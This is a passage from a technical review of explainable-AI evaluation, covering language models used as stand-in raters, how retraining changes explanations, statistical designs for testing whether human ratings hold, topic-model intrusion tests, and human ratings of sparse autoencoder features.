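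Adding explanations changed the predictions only slightly. In one example with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the classifier's idea of a dentist with words like "teeth" and "Dentistry" and another used "Scholarship" and "Professor", but both got an average score of 0.712. Explanations made a clearer difference on the harder task of distinguishing similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.

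One remedy is to replace the class names with "Class 0" and "Class 1", so that the simulator has to learn what they mean, but Poché and colleagues showed that this creates a new loophole. They invented an explanation that only names the predicted class, for example by linking "Class 0" to "surgeon". It reveals nothing about how the classifier works, yet it beat every real concept-based method. They recommend including such an explanation as a baseline, using several simulators and testing mainly on the classifier's errors.

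When language models give opinions instead of predictions, they can appear to distinguish between explanations more finely than people do. Wang and colleagues gave their flower task to GPT-4o and Mistral, collecting 38 responses from each to match the 38 people. Both models, like the people, rated having no explanation as worst. But GPT-4o also rated LIME differently from similar examples on all five statements, and Mistral did so on four, while the people showed no clear difference between the two. These results don't show that the models noticed something people had missed, because asking one model 38 times gives 38 very similar answers, and with so little variation even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. More samples can make a model's own ranking more precise, but they can't show how much people would vary.

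Substitutes are therefore most reliable for comparing very different kinds of explanation, where people's responses differ a lot and the language model can't do the task without help. They are useful for weeding out bad candidates before a human study. They are least reliable when the differences between explanations are small, as they often will be after a model is retrained or compressed. Language-model judges have already missed an effect of quantization (storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision), so unchanged ratings from a substitute are weak evidence of stability.

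## How retraining changes explanations and how to test whether ratings hold

Retraining a model can change its explanations a great deal while leaving its accuracy almost the same, as with the two film-review classifiers. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. As *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) recounts, the statistician Leo Breiman coined the term in 2001 for the fact that many different models can do the same task about equally well. A Rashomon set contains every model that is nearly as good as the best one:

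R(ε) = all models f for which loss(f) ≤ loss(best model) + ε

The loss measures how wrong a model's outputs are, and ε is how far a model's loss can exceed the best model's loss for it to be in the set. If the set is large, the random seed mostly determines which of its models a developer gets, and so which explanation people see.

Two models with the same accuracy can give different answers to some inputs, and we wouldn't expect their explanations of those answers to match. Explanations can also differ when behaviour is the same. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) found agents that visited the same states and chose the same actions but differed in which features their decisions depended on.

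### How much the explanations change

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, trained 100 small networks on each of three tabular datasets (beans, breast tumours and radar signals) and 20 networks to sort news articles by topic. Within each group, only the starting weights differed. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within 5% of the best, and compared two networks' explanations only for inputs that both put in the same class.

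The most important features, between 4 and 11 depending on the dataset, still differed widely in nearly all cases. When the researchers measured the distance between the full lists of scores, some methods looked quite consistent on the simpler tables. The top features are probably a better guide to how ratings will change, because raters usually see them. Müller and colleagues warn that explanations will "likely change drastically" after an update, and that nobody should reuse one model's explanation for another.

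Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, measured the change in a different way. They retrained models with a new seed, a new order of training examples or a new dropout rate (the share of units that training switches off at random). Then they trained a simple classifier to guess which of two models an explanation came from, and computed

consistency = 1 − average of 2 × |accuracy of the guesses − 0.5|

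A consistency of 1 means the guesses were no better than chance, and 0 means they were always right. The table gives results for the attribution method SHAP.

| Model | Task | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Handwritten digits | 94% | 0.94 |
| Small convolutional network | Handwritten digits | 98% | 0.03 |
| ResNet18 | Handwritten digits | 99% | 0.00 |
| Group of ten ResNets | Handwritten digits | 99% | 0.22 |
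| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | 76% | 0.33 |

Training a support vector machine has a single best solution, so the seed hardly matters. Neural network explanations with a consistency of zero may still have been similar, because a classifier could tell two models apart by a small, systematic difference in a few pixels that a person might never notice. However, the X-ray examples did show visible differences, some over the heart and lungs and some in the background.

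The same limitation may explain why two studies disagree about causes. Watson and colleagues found low consistency whichever of the three things they changed. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that the starting weights had a strong effect in several cases, while data order and dropout left explanations relatively consistent. The newer result is probably the better guide, because Watson and colleagues' measure was close to zero for every kind of change and so can't show which one matters most.

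### Separating the model from the explanation method

Some of the difference between two explanations can come from randomness in the explanation method. LIME and KernelSHAP, for example, give noisy scores when they sample too few altered inputs.

Müller and colleagues checked for this by explaining every input ten times with the same model and increasing the sample size until the explanations became stable. The software's default sample sizes, 25 and 50, were too small for many of the models. Some models needed up to 12 times as many samples or calculation steps as others, so a setting that works before retraining may be too low afterwards.

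Varying one seed at a time separates the two sources more cleanly. Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, did this with networks that predicted whether students would pass an online course. For each of four courses, Swamy trained five networks with different seeds and explained their predictions for 100 students. Swamy then ran the explanation method on the best network five times with different seeds. Changing the network's seed changed the importance scores far more than changing the method's seed, which made almost no difference for two of the courses. In one course, the time students spent on videos in week 10 had an importance of 0.34 for one network and 0.00 for another.

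Swamy also tried to make the explanations more consistent by training networks on slightly altered inputs designed to mislead them. Accuracy stayed the same, and in one course the share of features with any real importance fell from 18% to 5%. This is a smaller improvement than it seems, because two explanations that give most features a score of zero will automatically agree on those features, but may still disagree about the few that a teacher would act on.

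These studies measured explanations but did not measure people's ratings of them. A retrained review classifier might highlight "superb" and "moved" instead of "superb" and "acting", and people would probably approve of both explanations. Whether ratings hold is therefore a separate question, and the answer depends on what is supposed to stay the same.

### Averages, rankings and single verdicts

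Suppose people rate two explanation methods, A and B, on a five-point scale before and after the developers retrain a model with a different learning rate.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 4.1 | 3.6 | −0.5 |
| Method B | 3.8 | 3.7 | −0.1 |
| A's lead over B | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

A method's average is stable if its mean rating stays about the same. B's average is fairly stable, but A's isn't. The ranking is stable if the methods stay in the same order, and here the order reverses. A developer who chose A based on the first study would now be using the lower-rated method. If both methods' mean ratings had fallen by 0.5, neither average would have been stable, but the ranking would have stayed the same and A would still be the right choice.

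Rankings of explanation methods can also change when the model stays the same. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey in which 148 people picked the best explanations of animal photographs. ProtoPNet won overall with 1,045 points, ahead of ACE with 763. But ACE won for bison, and people with no experience of explanation tools preferred it. If a researcher used different photographs or recruited different people after retraining, the ranking could reverse for reasons unrelated to the model.

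Stability of the verdict means that people judge an individual element the same way before and after retraining. An average can hide changes in these verdicts. If people approve 70 of 100 feature labels before retraining and 70 afterwards, the approval rate is unchanged, but as few as 40 labels may have been approved both times, with 60 verdicts changed, 30 in each direction. These changes matter to anyone who relies on a particular label, for instance to monitor a model for a certain behaviour.

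Verdicts also change because people are inconsistent. If raters who see the same element twice repeat their verdict 85% of the time, then 80% agreement across retrained models suggests that retraining made little difference. Raters also can't judge an element that has disappeared, as when the new explanation no longer highlights "superb", and leaving such cases out makes the explanation look more stable than it is. It seems best to report both the share of elements that survive and the share of those whose verdict stays the same.

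### When ratings ought to change

Stable ratings are a good sign only if the explanations are still as good as before. In a 2018 paper, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of an image classifier with random numbers, which destroys what it has learned, and compared the saliency maps from before and after. A faithful map should change completely. Maps from some methods did, but those from Guided Backpropagation stayed much the same. People who rated the Guided Backpropagation maps by eye would probably have given similar scores both times, so their ratings would have been very stable but useless for telling the trained model from the randomized one. Dembinsky and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people struggle to judge explanations.

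A more recent experiment shows the same weakness in satisfaction ratings. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected an agent in a simple game about collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. After each round of corrections, the agent switched to a new strategy, which was sometimes worse. One group watched the old and new strategies on the board where they had just corrected the agent, and another watched them on a board chosen to show how they differed.

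When the new strategy was worse overall, people in the second group made the right choice 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% in the first. Average satisfaction with the explanations was nearly identical, at 4.90 and 4.98, so satisfaction ratings alone would not have revealed the difference in performance. People even gave the replay of the same board higher ratings for showing how their feedback had changed the agent, although it was worse at revealing harmful updates.

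Ratings can also change when the quality of the explanations doesn't. In Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment with offensive tweets, perceived understanding was lower when the model was less accurate, even though the explanations were about equally faithful. So a study of stability needs a measure of explanation quality that doesn't depend on the raters, such as a test that deletes the highlighted words. If faithfulness falls and ratings don't, the ratings aren't sensitive to faithfulness.

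It also helps to include some deliberately damaged explanations, such as ones that highlight random words. If raters don't mark these down, we can learn very little from their ratings staying the same after retraining. Some of the damaged explanations should still look sensible, so that raters can't reject them just for looking silly.

### A statistical model for the ratings

To compare ratings across settings, a researcher has to separate the effect of the setting from everything else that makes ratings vary. A mixed model does this by treating each rating as a sum:

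rating = overall average + setting + method + (setting × method) + rater + item + training run + remaining error

The setting term is the average change in ratings between settings, across all explanation methods. The method term is how much better people rate one method than another. The interaction, setting × method, is how much the gap between methods changes with the setting. In the invented example it is −0.4, the change in A's lead. The ranking can reverse only if there is an interaction, but some interactions leave it unchanged. If A's lead had shrunk from 0.3 to 0.1, A would still be ahead.

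This model treats raters and items as samples from larger groups, like the model Dinu and colleagues used for the Airbnb charts. It treats training runs the same way, because some runs happen to produce better explanations than others. For claims about rankings, the model should also allow a run to suit one method better than another. Otherwise, a run that happens to favour method B can look like a ranking reversal caused by the setting. When raters choose between correct and incorrect instead of giving points, the same terms can go into a logistic model.

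### Why each setting needs several training runs

Many comparisons use one trained model per setting. The difference between their average ratings is then

(effect of setting 2 − effect of setting 1) + (luck of run 2 − luck of run 1)

and no amount of rating can split this sum into its two parts. Recruiting 10,000 people would only measure the sum very precisely. If runs of the same setting typically differ from their average by 0.2 points, two such runs will differ from each other by about 0.2 × √2 ≈ 0.28 points. A gap of 0.3 between two settings with one run each would then be nothing unusual.

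One model per version can be enough if the question is about those particular models. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) compared two versions of a commercial face-recognition model, using a mixed-effects model with a term for each participant. They wanted to know how people respond to that update, so they didn't need to retrain anything. But to show that a higher learning rate generally lowers ratings, researchers would need several training runs at each learning rate.

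Developers can change some settings, such as numerical precision, after training. A researcher can then compare each trained model with its own altered version, which removes much of the random variation between training runs. The researcher still needs several such pairs, because the change may affect some models more than others.

The number of runs matters more than most people would expect. Ratings of the same run have something in common, and the intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much:

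ρ = variance between runs ÷ total variance of the ratings

With m ratings per run and N ratings in total, the number of independent ratings that would give the same precision is about

N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If one setting has three runs with 100 ratings each and ρ is only 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The 300 ratings then carry about as much information as 300 ÷ 5.95 ≈ 50 independent ones. The table covers other designs.

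| Training runs | Ratings per run | Total ratings | Equivalent independent ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 50 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 59 |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 122 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 207 |

Collecting ten times as many ratings of the same three runs adds little, because the effective number of ratings can never exceed 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60. Spreading the original 300 ratings over ten runs more than doubles the effective number. If training a large model ten times is unaffordable, it is more honest to limit the conclusion to the models that people rated. The value of 0.05 is an assumption. A small pilot study can give a rough estimate of it, but three or four runs are too few for a precise one.

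Detecting a change in ranking takes even more data because it depends on four averages, one for each method in each setting. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of 50 independent ratings has a standard error of 1 ÷ √50 ≈ 0.14. If the errors in the four averages are independent, the change in A's lead has a standard error of 0.14 × √4 = 0.28, so the reversal in the example, a change of 0.4, could easily be chance.

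### Showing that ratings are the same

A small or noisy study will usually find no significant difference in ratings between two settings, even if there is a large one. So the lack of a significant difference does not establish that ratings are stable, although researchers often conclude that it does.

Unlike a standard significance test, an equivalence test starts from the assumption that there is a difference large enough to matter. Before collecting data, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. If the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin, the data rule out larger differences in both directions. Shymanski and colleagues used this kind of reasoning for the satisfaction ratings in their Social Security study.

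Suppose the margin is 0.3 points and the ratings in two settings differ by 0.1. Under the same assumptions as before, with three runs per setting and 100 ratings per run, the 90% interval is about −0.3 to +0.5. It is this wide partly because six runs give only a rough estimate of how much runs vary. The difference isn't significant, but the study hasn't shown that the ratings are equivalent, because the data also fit a real difference of 0.4, which is outside the margin. With 20 runs per setting and 30 ratings per run, the interval would shrink to −0.05 to +0.25. This is within the margin, so the researcher could call the ratings equivalent.

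The margin has to suit the claim. Half a point may be a sensible margin for a single average, but it is too wide to show that A still beats B if A's original lead was only 0.3. A claim about rankings needs a test of the lead itself. An equivalence test also doesn't show whether the ratings were sensitive to quality. Ratings will pass it easily if raters give everything a 4, which is another reason to include damaged explanations.

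### When people notice the change

So far the raters have had no reason to think about an earlier version of the model, but real users often see explanations change. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) had online workers make a series of decisions with an AI's help and updated the AI halfway through. Everyone saw the same explanations at first. After the update, the explanations changed more for some groups than for others. The AI's recommendations were the same for all groups, so any difference between the groups came from the explanations.

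In one experiment, people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject most of them knew little about. In the other, they predicted whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan, where common sense is more useful. In both experiments, people noticed that the explanations had changed. In the loan experiment, trust and satisfaction rose when the new explanations fitted people's prior knowledge better than the old ones and fell when they fitted it worse, partly because people thought the model's accuracy had changed.

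People were evidently rating plausibility, and more plausible explanations raised their opinion of the AI even though its recommendations did not depend on the explanations. Wang and Yin found no reliable evidence that the changes affected how often people followed the AI's advice, but this does not show that the changes had no effect.

Without explanations, people may not notice an update. In Mohanty and colleagues' experiment, 252 people searched for matches to portraits from the American Civil War. In each of eight rounds, a face-recognition model from either 2017 or 2021 supplied the candidates, and participants didn't know which. After each round, they said whether the model was the same as in the round before. They were right 48.87% of the time. They reported a change in 57% of cases where the model had changed and in 62% of cases where it hadn't. The portraits usually differed from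 round to round, so the results would have looked different even with the same model.

Yet the same people rated the newer model higher for accuracy, averaging 33.6 compared with 18.3 on a scale from −100 to 100. Asking people whether something has changed is therefore a poor substitute for comparing their ratings. However, they were rating a model rather than explanations, and the two versions were very different, with the older one returning an average of 378 candidates per search and the newer one 20. Two training runs of the same model would usually differ much less, and the difference might well not show up in ratings.

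Announcing an update can itself affect users' impressions. In a second study, ten regular users of a photo-identification website could switch between the same two models, knowing which was new. Seven preferred the new one. Some thought the old one was slower, though both took equally long. Researchers should hide which version is which if they want to know whether the explanations themselves have become better or worse. If they want to know how users will react to an update, they should tell participants whatever real users would hear.

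Swamy looked at how experts react when two models give different reasons at the same time. The study recruited 20 people who taught and did research on learning. Five took part in pilots, so the results come from the other 15. They imagined teaching a large course and getting advice about three students, either from two human teaching assistants or from two AI models. The models had the same design and were both 96.65% accurate. For the first student, the two advisers gave slightly different reasons for the same prediction. For the second, the reasons were completely different, and for the third, the predictions differed too.

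Trust in the human assistants stayed about the same across the three students. Trust in the models fell, dropping considerably at the second student, where the models still agreed on the prediction. Some experts said disagreement is more acceptable between people than between models. Six said the models lacked a complete picture of the student, although the instructions gave the models and the assistants the same information. With 15 people, the size of these differences is very uncertain. The study also compared two models side by side, which isn't quite the same as comparing one model before and after an update.

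Three of the 15 participants could not imagine two models of the same design agreeing about a student for different reasons, though all of them found this believable for human assistants. Swamy's own networks routinely did this when only the random seed changed. People who don't know about the Rashomon effect may think this normal result of retraining means something has gone wrong, and lower their ratings even if each explanation is faithful to its own model.

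## Number of topics, sparsity and dictionary size

Unlike the random seed, some settings directly control how many parts an explanation has or how many are active at once. Examples are the number of topics in a topic model, the number of features used by the last layer of a classifier, and the sparsity level and dictionary size of an SAE. Researchers can vary such a setting and test whether people's judgements change with it.

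### Finding the word that doesn't belong

A topic model gives every word a probability in each topic and treats each document as a mixture of topics. People usually see only a topic's most probable words, such as "play, film, movie, theater, production". Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, introduced word intrusion to test whether such a list makes sense. They took a topic's five most probable words, added an intruder and asked people to pick the word that didn't belong. The intruder had a low probability in that topic but a high probability in another, so people couldn't spot it just because it was rare.

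Most people quickly find the intruder in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". In "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire" the words have nothing in common, so people guess, and guessing works one time in six. The score for a topic is

precision = people who picked the intruder ÷ people who answered

Word intrusion measures plausibility, even though participants don't give their opinions of the topics. A topic scores well if people see its words as related, regardless of why the model grouped them.

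Chang and colleagues compared three models. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) estimates each document's mixture of topics separately. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) assumes all the mixtures come from one distribution, in which topics occur almost independently. The correlated topic model (CTM) allows some topics to occur together more often than others. They fitted each model with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and to 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight crowd workers judged each list. The researchers removed proper nouns because the task had required too much general knowledge in early experiments.

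To measure statistical fit, they held back a fifth of the documents and calculated the probability each model assigned to the words in them. Every model fitted better with more topics. For LDA on the newspaper articles, going from 50 to 150 topics made the unseen words about 8% more probable on average. CTM fitted best in most cases.

CTM's topics nevertheless scored worst with human judges, and LDA's usually scored best. Precision tended to fall as fit improved, and pLSI's topics got worse as their number grew. A model can improve its fit by capturing any pattern of words occurring together, even one that people wouldn't recognise as a subject. LDA put "taxis" in a topic with "committee", "legislation", "proposal" and "republican", and seven of the eight workers picked it as the intruder.

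CTM's low scores may partly come from the test. Chang and colleagues point out that CTM's topics are related, so an intruder from a closely related topic could fit in quite well. The differences were also modest, since average precision was mostly between 0.65 and 0.80 while individual topics ranged from near 0 to 1. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* that such a study needs at least 15 people per topic, so eight were too few. The finding that better fit doesn't guarantee more coherent topics seems safe, but the evidence that increasing the number of topics makes them less coherent is weaker.

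In a second task, topic intrusion, people saw the title and opening of a document with four topics: the three most probable for that document under the model, and an improbable one. They had to pick the topic that didn't belong. Agreement between people and the model stayed nearly constant from 50 to 150 topics for LDA and pLSI. It was high for documents about one specific thing, such as the Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, and low for the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce. So adding topics may make word lists harder to understand without making the topics less suitable for their documents.

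### Intruder detection from 10 to 100 topics

In *A Poisson convolution model for characterizing topical content*, Airoldi and Bischof (2012) ran a larger randomized experiment on the number of topics. They fitted models with 10, 25, 50 and 100 topics to 2,246 documents and recruited 400 people for each model size. Each person looked for intruders in six lists, two from each of three methods.

The first method listed LDA's most frequent words. The second reordered LDA's words by a score called FREX, which combines how frequent a word is in a topic with how exclusive it is to that topic. The third used FREX with the researchers' own model. FREX is a harmonic mean of two percentile ranks:

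FREX = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ exclusivity rank + 0.5 ÷ frequency rank)

A word at the 99th percentile for frequency but only the 20th for exclusivity gets a FREX score of 0.33, while an ordinary average would give it about 0.60. The lower score helps keep out words that are common in every topic. In a collection of Reuters news, the most frequent words for the topic "Environment" began with "said" and "would", while the FREX list began with "Greenpeace", "environment" and "pollution".

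With LDA's most frequent words, people found the intruder about 50% of the time for small numbers of topics and 40% for 100 topics. Reordering LDA's words helped only when there were few topics. With the researchers' new model, people found the intruder between 70% and 80% of the time for every number of topics. LDA's average therefore changed with the number of topics, but it always ranked below the new model.

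Part of LDA's decline could come from the choice of intruders, which were among the top 20 words of another topic. The share of unique words in LDA's five-word lists fell from 82% with 10 topics to 52% with 100, and an intruder such as "year" can fit into many lists. But Airoldi and Bischof also had people rate the coherence of lists without an intruder, from 1 to 3. Those ratings fell for LDA too, while the new model's stayed at about 2.6, so LDA's lists probably did get worse. If the researchers fitted each model only once for each number of topics, though, some of the decline could be due to chance.

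A lower average doesn't mean fewer good topics. Airoldi and Bischof found that LDA still produced some highly coherent topics at the larger sizes, but a growing number of mediocre and poor ones outnumbered them. For a rough estimate, suppose people always find the intruder in a coherent topic and guess in all the others. If s is the share of coherent topics, then

detection rate = s + (1 − s) ÷ 6

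In a model with 10 topics, a rate of 50% gives s = 40%, or 4 coherent topics. In a model with 100 topics, a rate of 40% gives s = 28%, or 28 coherent topics. Someone who has to show every topic to users would prefer the smaller model, but a researcher who can throw away the bad topics might prefer the larger one.

### The dispute over automatic coherence scores

Paying people to look for intruders is expensive, so researchers developed automatic scores of coherence and now often use them to choose between models. The most common is normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how much more often two words occur near each other than they would by chance:

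NPMI = log[P(both) ÷ (P(first) × P(second))] ÷ −log P(both)

The probabilities come from counting words in a large collection of text, usually in windows of ten words. If two words each appear in 1% of windows and appear together in 0.5%, their NPMI is log(50) ÷ log(200), or about 0.74. Unrelated words score about 0. A topic's score combines the NPMI values for all pairs of its top words.

Earlier work had found that NPMI agreed reasonably well with human judgements, but only for older models such as LDA. Hoyle and colleagues examined 40 papers that introduced neural topic models, all of which claimed more coherent topics without having asked people to judge them.

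Hoyle and colleagues tested LDA and two neural models, each with 50 topics, on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles. NPMI was clearly highest for D-VAE, one of the neural models. People found intruders somewhat more often in D-VAE's topics but rated LDA's higher. Hoyle and colleagues also repeatedly sampled topics at random to check how often an automatic score showed a significant difference that people's judgements didn't support. Even for the best scores, about a fifth of the significant differences were false alarms.

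D-VAE's topics contained more obscure words. People said they knew the words about 70% of the time, compared with over 90% for the other two models. Some topics also make sense only to someone who knows the documents. The words "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "market" and "broker" appeared together in an LDA topic because the newspaper prints property listings. Only 23% of people found the intruder in that topic, which is close to guessing. Its NPMI, an automatic score, was 0.30, well above the 0.09 for the topic "city, mayor, state, New York", in which everyone found the intruder. NPMI was arguably the fairer measure of the property topic, because the topic accurately describes a type of article.

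Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) also varied the number of topics in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*. They fitted six methods with about 10, 25 and 50 topics to 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals. Five philosophy students did word intrusion tasks with four topic words and one intruder, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The automatic score was C_V, which is also based on how often words occur together. The table covers three of the methods.

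| Method | C_V, 10 topics | C_V, about 50 topics | Intruders found, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTopic | 0.52 | 0.62 | 90.0% |
| CFMF | 0.69 | 0.72 | 79.6% |
| Top2Vec | 0.72 | 0.80 | 69.3% |

The automatic ranking of these three methods is the reverse of the human one. Some methods had easier intruders because the selection rule didn't control how close in meaning an intruder was to the topic's words. Prouteau and colleagues corrected for this, and the order of the methods stayed the same.

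The number of topics also seemed to affect C_V and human performance differently. C_V was higher with about 50 topics than with 10 for all six methods, but people usually did better with fewer topics. With BERTopic, they found every intruder at 10 topics and 82% at 54. LDA was an exception, with better results at 54 topics than at 10. Anyone choosing the number of topics by C_V would therefore tend to choose more of them, perhaps making the topics harder for readers to understand.

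Prouteau and colleagues consider their evidence too limited for a firm conclusion about the number of topics. Each ten-topic model produced only ten lists, so one incomprehensible topic could lower its score by 10 percentage points.

The study also introduced a test of whether topics are distinct. Five other students saw eight words and said whether they came from one topic or two. Top2Vec, the worst method on word intrusion, did best here. The researchers mixed each topic with the one most similar to it, and that topic will usually be more similar in a model with 50 topics than in one with 10. The test therefore tends to get harder as the number of topics grows, so it is better for comparing methods with the same number of topics than for comparing models with different numbers.

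### Sparse and dense decision layers

An image classifier has many layers that turn a picture into a list of numbers, called deep features, and a final decision layer that computes a weighted sum of them for each class. In the standard ResNet-50, every class uses all 2,048 deep features. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) kept the deep features and replaced this dense layer with a sparse one, in which most weights are zero.

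They fitted the sparse layer with a method called the elastic net, which minimises

prediction error + λ × [(1 − α) × ½ × sum of squared weights + α × sum of absolute weights]

The absolute-value term in the penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, and raising λ removes more of them. On ImageNet, a layer with 20 to 30 features per class was nearly as accurate as the dense layer (72.2% versus 74.0%).

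Wong and colleagues then tested forward simulation. Crowd workers saw pictures representing five of the features that a layer used for a class, along with their weights, but not the class's name. They had to pick which of three photographs the model gave the highest probability for that class. They were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one, while guessing would give 33.3%. Each figure comes from about 1,000 tasks, so the gap is very unlikely to be luck. Workers also did better with the sparse layer when the right answer was a photograph of something else that the model had confused with the class, so they weren't just recognising the object.

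The sparse layer probably had an advantage because five features are a much larger part of the explanation when the model uses 25 than when it uses 2,048. It didn't learn new features, since both layers used the same deep features. When Wong and colleagues restricted each layer to its ten strongest features per class, the sparse layer's accuracy fell from 72.2% to 69.8%, while the dense layer's fell from 74.0% to 58.5%. A person who sees only a few of a dense layer's features is missing much of what determines its output, however clear those features are.

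This is the strongest evidence in this area that sparsity helps people predict a model's behavior. But it comes from only two settings, 25 and 2,048 features per class, so it doesn't show how well people would do with a number in between, such as 100.

### Rating SAE features without knowing their source

The sparsity of an SAE is the average number of features active at once, which researchers call L0. Many SAEs control it with a penalty in training:

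loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the feature activations

A larger sparsity penalty weight λ makes fewer features active, but it also makes the active ones too weak. Suppose a feature's activation should be 1 and λ is 1. The SAE then minimises (1 − f)² + f, which is smallest at f = 0.5, so it reports half the correct strength. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) fixed this with a design that decides separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is, and applies the penalty only to the first decision.

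The study tested whether the new features were as easy to understand as those of the older design. Raters saw features from both kinds of SAE in random order, without knowing which SAE or which layer of the language model each came from. For each feature, they read the texts that activated it most strongly, tried to write an explanation and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether it was interpretable. Hiding the source matters because the raters might otherwise have favoured the new design. The blinding was slightly incomplete because, owing to a technical problem, the raters judged some features from one part of Gemma-7B separately.

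Five raters judged 150 features from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. The researchers scored "No" as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2, and compared pairs of features with the same rater, model, layer and type of activation. Gated SAE features scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 and a p-value of 0.06. They are therefore unlikely to be noticeably worse, but the data don't settle whether they are better.

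The advantage was 0.40 points for features from multilayer perceptron outputs and close to zero elsewhere. This was one of several breakdowns, so it needs confirmation. The older SAEs also had dictionaries 50% larger, to make up for the extra computation needed to train a Gated SAE. Because both dictionary size and design differed, the ratings can't separate their effects.

Later in 2024, several of the same researchers used Gemma 2 9B to compare Gated SAEs with TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features, and JumpReLU SAEs, which activate a feature only above a learned threshold. For each design, they chose SAEs with about 20, 75 and 150 active features at each of nine places in the model, or 81 SAEs in total. Five raters each judged one feature from every SAE, giving 405 ratings. This time the raters saw examples of weak as well as strong activations. The three designs received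 similar ratings.

### Could 405 ratings have shown an effect of sparsity?

The first study broke down its human ratings by layer, type of activation and rater, and the second by design, but neither reported them by sparsity level. So although the second study included three levels of sparsity, its published ratings don't show whether people found features easier to understand with 20 active than with 150.

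A simple calculation shows what those ratings could have revealed. Suppose about 60% of answers were "Yes", which is an assumption, and treat the answers as independent. With n ratings on each side of a comparison, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ n)

To have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times that.

| Comparison between two sparsity levels | Ratings per level | Difference needed |
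|---|---|---|
| All designs and places combined | 135 | 17 percentage points |
| One design | 45 | 29 points |
| One place in the model | 15 | 50 points |

The combined data could have shown a large effect but would probably have missed a moderate one. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 1,500 ratings per level. The same limit applies to the three designs, which also had 135 ratings each, so designs described as "similar" could still differ by 10 points or more. The study never tested the designs for equivalence.

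Each level included 27 separately trained SAEs, so a single unusual training run couldn't have distorted the result much. Publishing the existing answers by sparsity level would at least rule out a very large effect.

Sampling features at random can also miss the ones users see most often. Features active on over 10% of tokens (words or parts of words) were more common in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs than in Gated SAEs, and they appeared mostly when sparsity was low. They made up less than 0.06% of any dictionary, so a random sample of 405 features would probably contain none. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features with 75 active on each token, the average feature is active on 0.06% of tokens, so one that is active on 10% appears roughly 175 times as often. If low sparsity mainly adds features like these, ratings of randomly chosen features will miss the effect. Sampling features in proportion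 to how often they are active would be closer to what users see.

Raters also judged the features one at a time, so they could say whether a feature was clear, but not whether 150 clear features for a single word are too many to make sense of. Testing that would require showing people all the active features together, or as many as they can manage, and giving them a task such as predicting the model's output.

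### Language-model judges since 2024

Most human ratings of SAE features from 2025 and 2026 are small checks on another method. The medical-search study and *C²R* each used only 30 features. Splitting 30 features across three sparsity levels would leave ten per level, far too few for a comparison. No human study described here varies the dictionary size of a language model's SAE while keeping everything else the same.

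Dictionary size may well matter, because a larger dictionary can split a broad feature into narrower ones, just as a larger topic model can split a broad subject. Narrow features may be easier to label, but they can also cause absorption, as when the maths feature stays off for algebra.

Researchers now often use language models as judges. The 2024 comparison of three designs already did so alongside its human ratings. Google's Gemini Flash wrote an explanation for each of 1,000 features per SAE, 200 times as many as people rated, and then predicted each feature's activations from its explanation. This test found small differences between the designs, which 135 human ratings per design could easily have missed. But Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same texts it had used to write the explanations, which makes the task easier. The main results also combined SAEs of very different sparsity.

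Topic-model research has moved in the same direction. Prouteau and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Yang and colleagues to have language models do word-intrusion tasks and rate coherence.

Other work relies mainly on measures that involve no judgement of meaning. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) introduced a setting, d, for how many numbers define each feature's direction. With d = 7, an SAE for the language model Qwen2.5-3B learned 293 times fewer values for these directions than a standard SAE and preserved the model's predictions 84% as well. The paper's three main measures are reconstruction error, the effect on the model's predictions and the share of features that never activate. None of these can show whether people would understand the features equally well at d = 7.

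A language-model judge could compare sparsity levels and dictionary sizes at a scale that human raters can't match. But if it rates narrow features too highly, larger dictionaries will look better than they are. Checking its ratings against human ratings at one sparsity level wouldn't rule this out, so the human check should include features from every setting compared.

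## Vision models of different size and training

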